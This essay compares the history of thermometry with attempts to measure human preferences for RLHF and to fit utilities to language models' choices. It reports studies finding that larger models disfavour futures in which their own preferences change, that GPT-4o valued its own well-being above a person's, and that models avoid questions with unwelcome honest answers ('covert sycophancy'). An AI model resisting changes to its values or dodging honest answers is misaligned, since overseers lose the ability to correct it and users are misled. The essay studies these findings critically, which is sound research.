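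Li and colleagues treat disagreement as information about people's values, which is another reason to be cautious about filtering. In their data, raters who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Filtering out inconsistent raters might not affect any of these groups more than others, because such traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent. But a rater can be consistent for a bad reason, such as always preferring the longer answer.

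*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* is more cautious about filtering than its headline figures suggest. It leaves open whether filtering improves reward models, and accepts that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. To the objection that a statistical model with a separate error rate for each rater could handle the inconsistencies, it replies that such a model would still assume that a person with no opinion has one and reports it with errors. This is a good reply, because a developer who personalises a model to someone who rates the same greeting 10 and 100, for example, is fitting it to a preference that person doesn't have.

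Developers can accept the paper's claim that validity comes before aggregation and still combine ratings before they know which ones express real preferences. They can repeat some items in each round of rating, find out which questions get unstable answers, and improve those questions for the next round.

### Reports of hotness

Some alignment researchers think that a neural network trained to imitate human judgements will also learn the errors that people share. Suppose nobody had invented the thermometer, and engineers trained a network on thousands of people's reports of how hot things felt. The network would save people the trouble of touching things and average out some of their individual quirks. But it would also learn that a metal railing is colder than the wooden bench next to it, because it feels colder, even when both are at the same temperature.

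The thermometer was so useful because it gives each object a single number that predicts which of two objects will warm and which will cool when they touch, whoever takes the reading. People's reports of how hot things feel would not have revealed this regularity on their own. A reward model also produces a single number, but it is trained only to predict more ratings.

One reply is that human reports are sometimes the right measure. If a landlord wants to know whether a flat feels cold to its tenants, she should ask them, because a thermometer reading is only indirect evidence. Preferences, like feelings of cold, exist in people's heads. The reports may be noisy, but so are thermometer readings, and the average of many people's reports can be quite precise.

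Human ratings are the right measure for some of the things that developers ask raters about. An answer's friendliness depends on how people take it, but the correctness of medical advice doesn't, and "helpful" mixes the two kinds of judgment. Even where ratings are the right measure, nobody knows exactly what goes into them, so it is hard to predict how raters will respond to something new, such as an answer that a model has written to look better than it is. A network that imitates the raters will have the same problem and add errors of its own.

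Developers could test whether a reward model captures more than rating habits by using its scores to predict something other than ratings, such as whether people who followed a model's advice were glad of it a month later.

### Wanting something and endorsing it

People may regret having a preference even when it is stable. A smoker can want a cigarette every morning and also want to be free of the craving. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, and the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that this may make preferences unmeasurable. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, and a single choice between two answers does not show which of them produced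 it.

The main objection to preference data in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is that the same choices can have different causes. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to correct for this by setting aside choices people make under the influence of addiction or without full information. But to decide which choices to set aside, they need a view about what is good for people, which the preferences do not supply.

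Edelman and colleagues also argue that nobody can elicit preferences well without a theory of value, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher must already understand integrity well enough to know that promises kept under pressure are relevant. If this were strictly true, measuring values before having a theory of them would be hopeless, but a rough, everyday understanding may be enough to start. Thermometer makers tried ice, butter and boiling water as fixed points because they knew from ordinary experience how hot or cold these were, and they replaced those that worked badly.

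### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), of the Meaning Alignment Institute, developed a way to ask people directly about the values they endorse, with funding from OpenAI. Their paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to be intimate, but only intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what she cares about in the friendship.

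They tested the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a model should consider in its reply. If he answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked what good thing the rule protects, when he had lived by it himself, or whom he admired for doing so.
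3. The chatbot summarised the result as a "values card", with a title, a short description and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could edit the card until he was satisfied.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who had moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
5. If most of those asked said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The network of arrows is the moral graph.

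The cards are meant to be more specific than words like "honesty". In one of the paper's examples, one person's card, "Epistemic Humility", is about looking for doubts that arise from the limits of her methods. Another person's card, "Embodied Authenticity", is about noticing bodily sensations that show whether he fully stands behind what he is saying. Both people would say that they value honesty, and a rating task would not reveal the difference.

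To find the wisest values for a given context, the researchers used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then A's win over B also raises D's score. The scores rank the values, but they depend on how many comparisons people happened to make, so there is no reason to think equal gaps between scores mean equal differences in wisdom.

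The interviews and judgements took a typical participant 15 minutes. 97% of participants finished with a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt the process represented them well. When participants were shown where their value stood in the graph, 89% said its position was fair. Only one small group of values formed a circle, in which each was judged wiser than the last.

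The researchers also tested whether the graph ranks the values of people with relevant experience higher. They identified 60 conversations in which a participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank rankings as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers ranked values by vote count. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value on one question.

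### What the participants were agreeing with

The main weakness of this method is its reliance on GPT-4, which conducts the interview, writes the card and composes the stories. The researchers also designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. When participants agree about which value is wiser, they may be agreeing about values or responding to a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by giving half the participants a story in which the change runs in the opposite direction. If most of them also thought the person had become wiser, the arrows would be weak evidence of which values people consider wiser.

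The high approval figures have a similar problem. Wu's participants accepted most of the choices the experimenter had secretly reversed. People might just as easily accept a well-written card that doesn't quite describe what they value, especially after a friendly conversation about what matters to them. Swapping some of the cards would test this too.

The format also excludes some disagreements. In one case, a participant's first thought was that the model should tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. In the interviews, answers like this were turned into values such as finding ways for her to consult trusted mentors and to connect the choice to her faith. The researchers see this as getting beneath ideology to what people really care about, and participants who began with slogans felt as well represented as the others. But someone who believes abortion is wrong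 has a view about what the girl should do, and a list of things to consider omits it. Part of the agreement in the graph may come from removing the claims people disagree about.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the cards would generalise by asking participants which values were wise to apply to their chosen question, and mixing in cards that people had written for the other two questions. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards from their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that many of the cards are so general that they fit advice about abortion as well as advice about homework.

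Many participants said the interview gave them a clearer idea of what was important to them. Kanwal and Tran argue that eliciting a preference always intervenes in how it forms, and these interviews are a clear example. De Luc had a similar problem when putting a thermometer into his air-free water let air back in. He could treat the air as contamination, but a person who has thought harder about her values may regard her new answer as the better one. Whether the interview improved her answer or merely changed it depends partly on whether she still endorses it later, without the chatbot.

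Edelman and colleagues have since made the moral graph one example of a larger programme, which they call "thick models of value". These models record why people value something and how it relates to their other values, not just what they prefer. The researchers describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and say it is an open question whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations.

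The graph would not replace ratings, because a developer still has to turn it into training data, and one method Klingefjord and colleagues suggest is to have people rate how well each answer fits the winning value. That question is narrower than which answer is better, and probably easier to answer consistently.

### Giving both to the same people

Campbell and Fiske would have asked whether ratings and interviews agree about the same person. Klingefjord and colleagues compared their moral graph study with two exercises they ran on Pol.is, a website where people submit statements and vote on each other's, and found that the moral graph participants were more satisfied with the process. This does not settle the question, because different people took part in each and voting on statements is not the same as rating answers.

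Li and colleagues also gave their 100 raters standard questionnaires about their values, moral concerns and empathy. Together with demographic details such as age and education, the answers explained only 2.3% of the variation in the harm ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the traits to interact. Neither figure could have been very high, because most of the variation came from differences between the requests. Still, raters' stated general values were little help in predicting how they would rate a particular request.

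Values cards are more specific, so they ought to do better. Researchers could interview people about the abortion question and, on another day, have the same people choose between pairs of replies to the girl. Someone who had not seen the choices could then predict them from each person's card. If the predictions were right only about half the time, the cards would not help predict the choices. The predictions should also be more accurate with a person's own card than with a stranger's, since otherwise the cards might only describe replies that everybody likes.

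If a person's choice conflicted with her interview answers, neither would automatically be right. She might have chosen hastily, or the chatbot interviewing her might have talked her into something. The researchers could show her both and ask which she stands by, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with people whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them.

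## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

A researcher can give a language model the same choice thousands of times, in any wording, which makes models convenient subjects for the kind of experiment that Mosteller and Nogee ran on fifteen gamblers. AI safety researchers also have a practical reason to run such experiments. If a model's choices follow a stable ranking of outcomes, that ranking might help predict what the model will do unsupervised. "Preference" here means a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

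### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utilities to the choices of 23 language models. Their 500 outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They proceeded as follows:

1. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer with one letter.
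2. They asked ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.
3. They did this for 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. A program favoured pairs that seemed close in utility and outcomes that had not come up often.
4. They fitted a utility to each outcome and tested the utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting.

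The fit uses a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next around an average. If outcome x has average utility μx and standard deviation σx, and likewise for y, then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a holiday has an average utility of 1 and a bicycle 0, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8. The square root is then 1, and the formula predicts that the model will pick the holiday 84% of the time. This version goes back to Thurstone, whose definition of indifference Mosteller and Nogee used, and it behaves much like the Bradley–Terry formula.

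In the test, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the outcome the model picked more often. The test therefore checks the order of the utilities but gives little evidence about the sizes of the gaps between them.

### Coherence and capability

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the utilities predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to random answers, they predicted only 50.3%. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of all sets of three outcomes, while random answers would produce them in a quarter.

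More capable models were more coherent. Across the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Three further results followed the same trend:

- The utilities of gambles came closer to what expected utility theory requires.
- Models increasingly gave their highest-utility option when they answered open questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time.
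- A simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, called a linear probe, could predict the fitted utilities. It was barely better than guessing for a small model and nearly as accurate as the utilities themselves for a large one.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "value systems have already emerged in AIs". Worryingly, they found that GPT-4o's utility was higher for its own well-being than for that of a middle-class American, and that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot. But larger models were also more averse to gaining power by force.

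Coherence may rise with capability partly because more capable models read the questions better. A small model that misreads many of them will look incoherent whatever its preferences are. The probes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers trained them on the same choices. They show that a network contains the information needed to predict its answers, but not that it uses this information to decide anything else.

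### Ten lives for one

The best-known finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of saving different numbers of people from each country and fitted a curve,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

with separate values of a and b for each country. They then worked out how many people from one country have the same utility as a given number from another. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

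exp((b₂ − b₁)/a).

A rate of ten to one therefore needs a gap in b of 2.3 × a, which is the gap in utility between saving ten people and saving one person from the same country. If a model's utilities rise slowly with the number of people, a will be small, and a small difference in b between countries will produce a large exchange rate. A slight effect of wording could also produce a large rate.

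It is also unclear what the model was comparing, because the prompt describes each outcome as an observation about the world, and the answer depends on what the model already assumes. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this but report little distortion in practice. They give the example of a model that believes cancer has already been cured, and so might assign little utility to observing that it has been. Similarly, the news that 1,000 people in a country have been saved from a terminal illness implies that 1,000 people there were terminally ill. A model might rank this news differently for two countries because it expects different rates of illness, even if it values their people equally.

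### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues varied how they asked the questions, much as Regnault varied the glass of his thermometers. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the wording, relabelled the options and placed the question within pages of computer code. The utilities for two OpenAI models stayed highly correlated across these changes.

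This is good evidence of reliability, but even the readings of mercury and water thermometers are highly correlated. A high correlation is also easy to get when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid impact. Many pairs of similar outcomes could swap ranks without lowering the correlation much, and a claim about how a model values people from two countries depends on pairs like these.

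The order of the options mattered more. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer A, whichever outcome that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. For example, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but its choice did not depend on the order when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format has no option for it. They average the two orders, so that "always A" counts as an even split, and the resulting utilities predict held-out choices better.

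Their interpretation fits the example with the car. But an even split could also mean that the model has no view, or that its choice depends on details the question leaves out. If the model can only answer A or B, its answers don't show which of these explanations is right.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found larger effects in questionnaires about values. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four possible answers. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical difference between countries in the human data was 0.114, about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers. These changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than that. Random variation is unlikely to explain the shifts, because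 they set the models to give their most probable answer each time. A researcher who used only one format could easily conclude that a model has Japanese or Brazilian values when she has mostly measured the effect of the format.

Khan and colleagues also report that some of the main findings of *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when a model is allowed to say it is indifferent. This means that a forced choice can make a faint tendency look like a firm ranking. Forced choices may still be useful, however. People who say they don't mind where they eat often turn out to have a favourite when someone makes them choose, and economists have long learned from such choices.

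### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices indicate. The preferences in *Utility Engineering* are stated, because the models' answers have no consequences. Other researchers have compared models' stated preferences with their choices in more detailed situations, and the size of the gap between the two depends heavily on which answers the models are permitted to give.

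*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 models. The researchers got the stated rankings by asking models directly which of two values matters more, and the revealed rankings from models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each action favours some values over others. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In some conditions models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", and the researchers left those answers out of the rankings.

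| Answers allowed when stating values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options only | Two options only | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Two options only | Much higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Also "equal" or "depends" | Also "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

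The improvement in the second row makes sense because when a model can decline the comparisons it has no firm answer to, its remaining answers reflect its stronger tendencies. These are more likely to appear in the dilemmas too. In the third row, many models answered "depends" or "equal" to nearly every dilemma, so the revealed ranking relied on the few choices that remained. The collapse in that row therefore does not mean that models act against their stated values.

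"Depends" is often a sensible answer to a moral dilemma. But if it is a model's honest answer, the neat ranking from forced choices describes only what the model does when it can't answer "depends".

Even the link with capability depended on the format. Under the conditions in the second row, more capable models had a smaller gap between stated and revealed rankings, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models. The other two rows showed no clear relationship. Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. This seldom brought its choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away.

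### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities have any influence outside the questionnaire. They first repeated the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

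The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of writing without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

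If the models worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the first version should have won more often. Over 8,400 pairs, it won about half the time. Zhou and Ackerman also ran comparisons to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality when there was one:

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first one won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
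| A plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Winning funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models' writing showed the same pattern. Asking them to try hard made their incident reports about 66 words longer, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words.

These comparisons make the result much more informative than a failure to find an effect would be on its own, because they show that the models could write better when asked and that the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman also ruled out several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were also not already doing their best, since a plea for effort improved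 the essays and a preferred outcome did not.

Most of the outcomes were good, which is a weakness. In three of the four domains, the choice was between saving some people or animals and saving others, and a writer might reasonably try equally hard for both. Models did produce worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they can respond to what their work will bring about. But the researchers chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so this effect may be unrelated to the fitted utilities. The researchers also did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

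### Choosing a task and then doing it

Effort is only one way to measure a preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. They point out that some earlier studies called a preference "revealed" when the model had only made a choice in a hypothetical story. The same criticism applies to the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*.

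In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like this one, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when both tasks required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

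In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They favoured explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Based on the scores that Wang and colleagues report, such a question would lose to an otherwise equal one about 86% of the time. They call this avoidance covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question never has to give a flattering answer to it.

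Nearly all the models had the same favourite category of questions, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure". To create these questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked and then had a model devise questions that would lead to similar texts. A preference for them could mean that models pick the questions whose answers they are most likely to write anyway. The quality of the writing may also have played a part, because the models generally preferred well-written questions, and an AI wrote the leisure questions while Quora users wrote the others.

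Having to do the task makes the choice more like a real one, but nobody knows whether a tedious task is any burden to a model. Economists, by contrast, pay participants according to their choices because they already know that people want money. Still, the study replicated *Utility Engineering*'s finding that preferences become stronger and less circular as models become more capable. The trend is more credible than it was from *Utility Engineering* alone because the study used different outcomes, a different formula and actual tasks.

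Together, the study and the writing contests suggest that a model's preferences can affect which task it picks without affecting how well it does the task.

### Tests for answers that nobody can check

Economists had to judge preferences without a correct answer to check against long before language models existed. For example, a government deciding whether to clean up a river may want to know how much households would pay for the cleanup. A clean river has no market price, so economists ask people how they would vote on a policy with a given cost. Over decades, they have developed tests of whether the answers can be trusted. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposed in October that AI researchers use these tests on language models.

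The best-known test of survey answers is the scope test, which checks that people value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one it contains. If someone would pay $100 to clean one lake but only $60 to clean that lake and another, an economist can tell that something is wrong with the answers without knowing what a clean lake is really worth. Answers should also respond to price and income, and different ways of asking should give similar results. Some tests are harder to apply to language models. Economists check whether people believe the survey will influence a decision, and the counterpart for a model is to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

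Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality in the central United States. Each model advised a family of four to vote yes or no on a policy that would cost the family between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. Asking for advice makes the scope test stricter, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a strictly larger improvement has made a mistake, while a person who fails the test may be confused about their own wishes.

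The models differed most on the simplest test, whether they recommended fewer yes votes as the tax rose. In the first round of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 and the family's income was $75,000. At $3,000, GPT-4o mini still recommended yes 87% of the time, while the rate for the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, fell to 0% and 8%.

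The survey rated water from level 1, its natural state, to level 6, extreme degradation. A policy that raises all water to at least level 2 delivers everything that a policy with a minimum of level 3 does, and more. These are the estimated values for a family with an income of $75,000, in dollars a year:

| | Minimum level 3, near home | Minimum level 2, near home | Minimum level 2, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
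| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,220 | 1,808 | 651 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,184 | 3,156 | 801 |
| People in the original survey | 217 | 492 | 225 |

Both models pass the scope test here, and both value water near home more, as people do. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, failed a different kind of scope test. In five of eight comparisons, they valued improving a whole region less than improving only the part around the family's home.

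The newest models passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score, but their values were on average about four and six times as high as people's. Passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. A model could pass by following a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. It may also have learned what the tests check from economics literature in its training data.

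Changing the format exposed problems that the scope test missed. When Alexander and Kling asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for the highest tax the family should accept, instead of a yes or no, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had always voted yes at $3,000. Letting it reason before naming a figure multiplied its answers by 2.8. The order of the two options may also have biased the yes-or-no votes, because the researchers never swapped it.

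### What a good fit shows

A program that always picks whichever outcome comes first in the alphabet would never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and utilities fitted to its choices would predict nearly all the held-out choices. A good fit within one elicitation therefore shows that some ranking predicts the answers to that kind of question, but not whether the ranking reflects anything a person would call a value.

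In a more realistic example from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues told a single model to answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. One model can evidently produce several orderly rankings, depending on the character in the prompt. The ranking it gives without such an instruction may belong to the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play, and may not carry over to other situations.

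To show that a model's ranking carries over beyond forced choices, researchers need agreement between methods that could easily have disagreed. Rewording a forced choice is a weak test because the new version keeps the A-or-B format. Stronger tests would drop that format, by asking the model to answer in its own words, letting it pick real tasks, or observing what it does with a budget.

Defenders of fitted utilities can reply that studies have already found some of this agreement, and that Zhou and Ackerman looked for it in the wrong kind of behaviour. A surgeon may think it better to save a child than a ninety-year-old and still operate on both with equal care, but her preference matters when she has to decide whom to treat first. Likewise, an AI system that distributes money or medicine could do harm through its choices, however well it writes. In a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues,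 which Zhou and Ackerman cite, models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Utilities from forced choices also predicted most of the largest models' answers to open questions, which had no option letters for the models to favour.

I think this reply successfully defends using fitted utilities to predict choices, and it means the writing contests offer only limited reassurance about safety. But it doesn't show that a model has one system of values that guides it everywhere. That would require the model's utilities to predict its choices when those choices have consequences, and to do so better than another model's utilities. This will be hard to show for the most capable models, because Mazeika and colleagues found that their utilities are becoming more alike.

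## What the cases share, and how values differ from temperature

The table sets the seven cases side by side.

| Case | Starting judgement | Anchor | Test of agreement | Extension | Role of theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First thermometers | Touch | Melting ice and steam | Same fluid, different construction | Air thermometers to about 340°C | Slight | Reliable by 1847 |
| Kilns and Siberian cold | Ordinary signs of heat and cold | Melting and freezing points of metals | Instruments that work in different ways | Rules carried over from ordinary temperatures | Slight | Wedgwood's figures rejected; rough agreement by the 1830s |
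| Absolute temperature | Air thermometer readings | Ice and boiling water, later the triple point of water | Corrected readings from several gases | Fixed points from neon to copper | Defines the quantity | Secure, with small corrections continuing |
| Utility in economics | Which option someone picks | Two outcomes set at 0 and 1 for each person | Choices against prices | From simple bets to complicated ones | Complete before most experiments | Methods disagree even about order |
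| Psychological tests | People's judgements of themselves and others | None accepted | Correlations between tests | New uses, each needing its own check | Loose | Useful rankings, no agreed unit |
| Human ratings and interviews | Which answer or value seems better | Mostly none | Same item repeated or reworded | Reward models score answers nobody has rated | A formula for how picks arise | Useful in training; meaning disputed |
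| Choices of language models | Which outcome a model picks | Arbitrary zero and unit | Rewording, open questions, real tasks | Writing contests and choices of task | A formula borrowed from psychology | Predicts choices but not effort |

Having a theory does not explain why some of these attempts succeeded and others stalled. Economists had an exact theory before they ran most of their experiments, yet people still ranked the same options differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Regnault had no accepted theory of heat, but his air thermometers agreed to within about 0.3°C. Working in physics did not guarantee success either, since Irvine's followers failed to find absolute zero and their estimates differed by thousands of degrees.

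More importantly, when two thermometers disagreed, experimenters could often find a cause outside the thing they were measuring. Once Regnault had traced the disagreement to the thermometers' glass, which was not part of the bath, he knew what to distrust. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found a plausible cause for preference reversals, the weight that people give to the prize when they price a bet. But how someone weighs a prize may be part of her preference, so an experimenter who knows the cause still doesn't know which answer to correct.

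Thermometer makers also had anchors, such as melting ice, which has the same temperature in Paris as in Uppsala. Nobody has found an outcome that everyone values equally. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on measuring AI progress, similarly complains that AI capability has few external anchors, and adds that people's intuitions about AI differ widely, whereas they mostly agree about hot and cold. Intuitions about values fall somewhere in between. People agree that a child's life matters more than a tidy kitchen, but the raters in the *PluriHarms* study disagreed a lot about requests of medium to high harmfulness.

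Temperature was also easier to measure because two bodies left in contact reach the same temperature, so a thermometer can take on the temperature of almost anything it touches. A questionnaire has no such contact with the values it is supposed to measure.

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, says that in clear cases of successful quantification, the distances between measured values stay stable under controlled conditions, and different instruments agree precisely on those distances. He thinks nobody has shown this for well-being or mental health. The work on utility and on raters' preferences has not met this standard either.

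### Why agreement counts

For Chang, a measure is trustworthy because it fits with other measures, with theory and with earlier judgements. The METR researcher who ran a book club on *Inventing Temperature* explains the same history differently. Fires feel hot, snow cools whatever lies in it, ice melts when it gets hotter, and days are warmer at some times of year. Each of these has many causes, but they go together so regularly that people suspected a single cause. On this view, agreement between thermometers matters only as evidence that they all respond to one thing, which deserves the name "temperature".

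Many other quantities, such as absolute temperature raised to the power 2.7, would rank baths in the same order as temperature does. The researcher prefers temperature because it relates to other things more simply, and counts a property as "more real" the more things it affects in simple ways. Some members of the book club thought this was compatible with Chang's book, but the researcher takes no position on whether it is.

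The two readings lead to different advice about preference. Suppose a person's ratings, choices and interview answers fit together. A coherentist would have good reason to accept them as measuring that person's preferences. Someone looking for a common cause would first want to know what the cause is, since it might be a halo effect or a wish to appear consistent, and would be more willing to give up the word "preference". The researcher recommends starting from the phenomena and looking for whatever common factors turn up, instead of naming a cause in advance and then looking for it. Describing heat turned out to require two quantities, and describing preference might require several, perhaps one for cravings and another for considered commitments.

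The common-cause reading is more useful in practice because it specifies what kind of agreement to look for. Its weakness is that distinct properties can rise and fall together in every case observed so far. The researcher credits this warning to Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model that reviewed the post. How cold objects feel matches their temperature when they are all made of wood, but not when some are metal. Similarly, the articles people click on may mostly be ones they are glad to have read, until software selects articles for clicks. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the methods differ in design and cover a wide range of situations.

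### Preferences that change with context

Regnault assumed that a bath has one temperature at a time. A person may have no single ranking of candour and kindness, because the ranking changes with the setting and the people present. Two methods that disagree could then both be right, and comparability would be a much weaker test.

The best reply is to make the context part of the quantity. Water's boiling point depends on air pressure, and the Royal Society's committee corrected for this. Earthquake intensity, a measure of shaking and its effects, differs from place to place for the same earthquake. Ohnesorge considers intensity maps an excellent guide to where people should move away or build differently. A researcher could likewise measure how much someone values candour from a doctor and, separately, from a friend, and apply Regnault's test within each context.

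This works only if a few features of the context account for most of the variation. Air pressure is one number, and its effect is the same for everybody. If preferences also depend on mood, wording and the order of the options, a measure that specified all of these would merely list people's answers. Researchers can't tell in advance whether a few features will be enough, but they can find out by questioning the same people repeatedly in different settings.

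### Predicting choices and endorsing them

A thermometer only has to predict how bodies will behave, but a measure of value has to both predict people's behaviour and reflect what they would endorse, and these two aims can conflict. The philosopher Leonard Dung gives an example in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. Some people might think that long, nuanced answers from a chatbot are often more helpful than users rate them, because such answers are rewarding but take time and concentration. If they are right, a reward model that predicted ratings perfectly would still be a poor measure of helpfulness, and developers who relied on it would underestimate how hard it is to make a model helpful.

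Endorsing something is arguably also behaviour, so researchers could observe it. They could ask users a week later which answer they would want again, and compare the replies with the ratings. But someone would still have to decide how much endorsement counts, since people may endorse advice because it flattered them, or disown a harmless pleasure out of embarrassment. Physicists choosing between mercury and air thermometers had no comparable decision to make.

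### Choosing the measure is a value judgement

Deciding how much endorsement counts is a value judgement, and designing a measure involves many others. Ohnesorge calls a choice value-laden if the evidence does not settle it and it has morally significant consequences. Choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit is not value-laden, because it has no such consequences. A government does make a value-laden choice when it decides whether to count the carbon dioxide from making a car against the country that produced the car or the one that bought it. Both figures are factual, but they are likely to lead to different policies.

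Dung argues that alignment research relies on normative assumptions more than most sciences do. Calling a model better aligned implies that its behaviour has become more desirable, so even an experimental result depends on some view of what is desirable. Researchers could answer that they claim only that a training method works if "harmless" means what they take it to mean, but Dung says they rarely put it that way. In his overview, none of the empirical studies' abstracts describes any assumption as ethical or normative, although he admits that he has not reviewed the field systematically.

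Some philosophers want the people affected by a measure to help make these choices. In one project, people who use a British charity's services helped define well-being and choose the questions for measuring it. Ohnesorge objects that this approach assumes scientists can reach a proper quantitative scale in many ways, one for each group's values. He argues that nobody has shown this to be possible, and gives the measurement of earthquakes as a counterexample.

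Early intensity scales used signs that ordinary people cared about and could report. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, with criteria that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Scientists studied intensity for about a century without making clear progress towards an interval scale, and different signs could suggest different levels for the same place. In 1935 Charles Richter proposed a scale of magnitude based on seismographs:

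M = log₁₀(A / A₀(d)).

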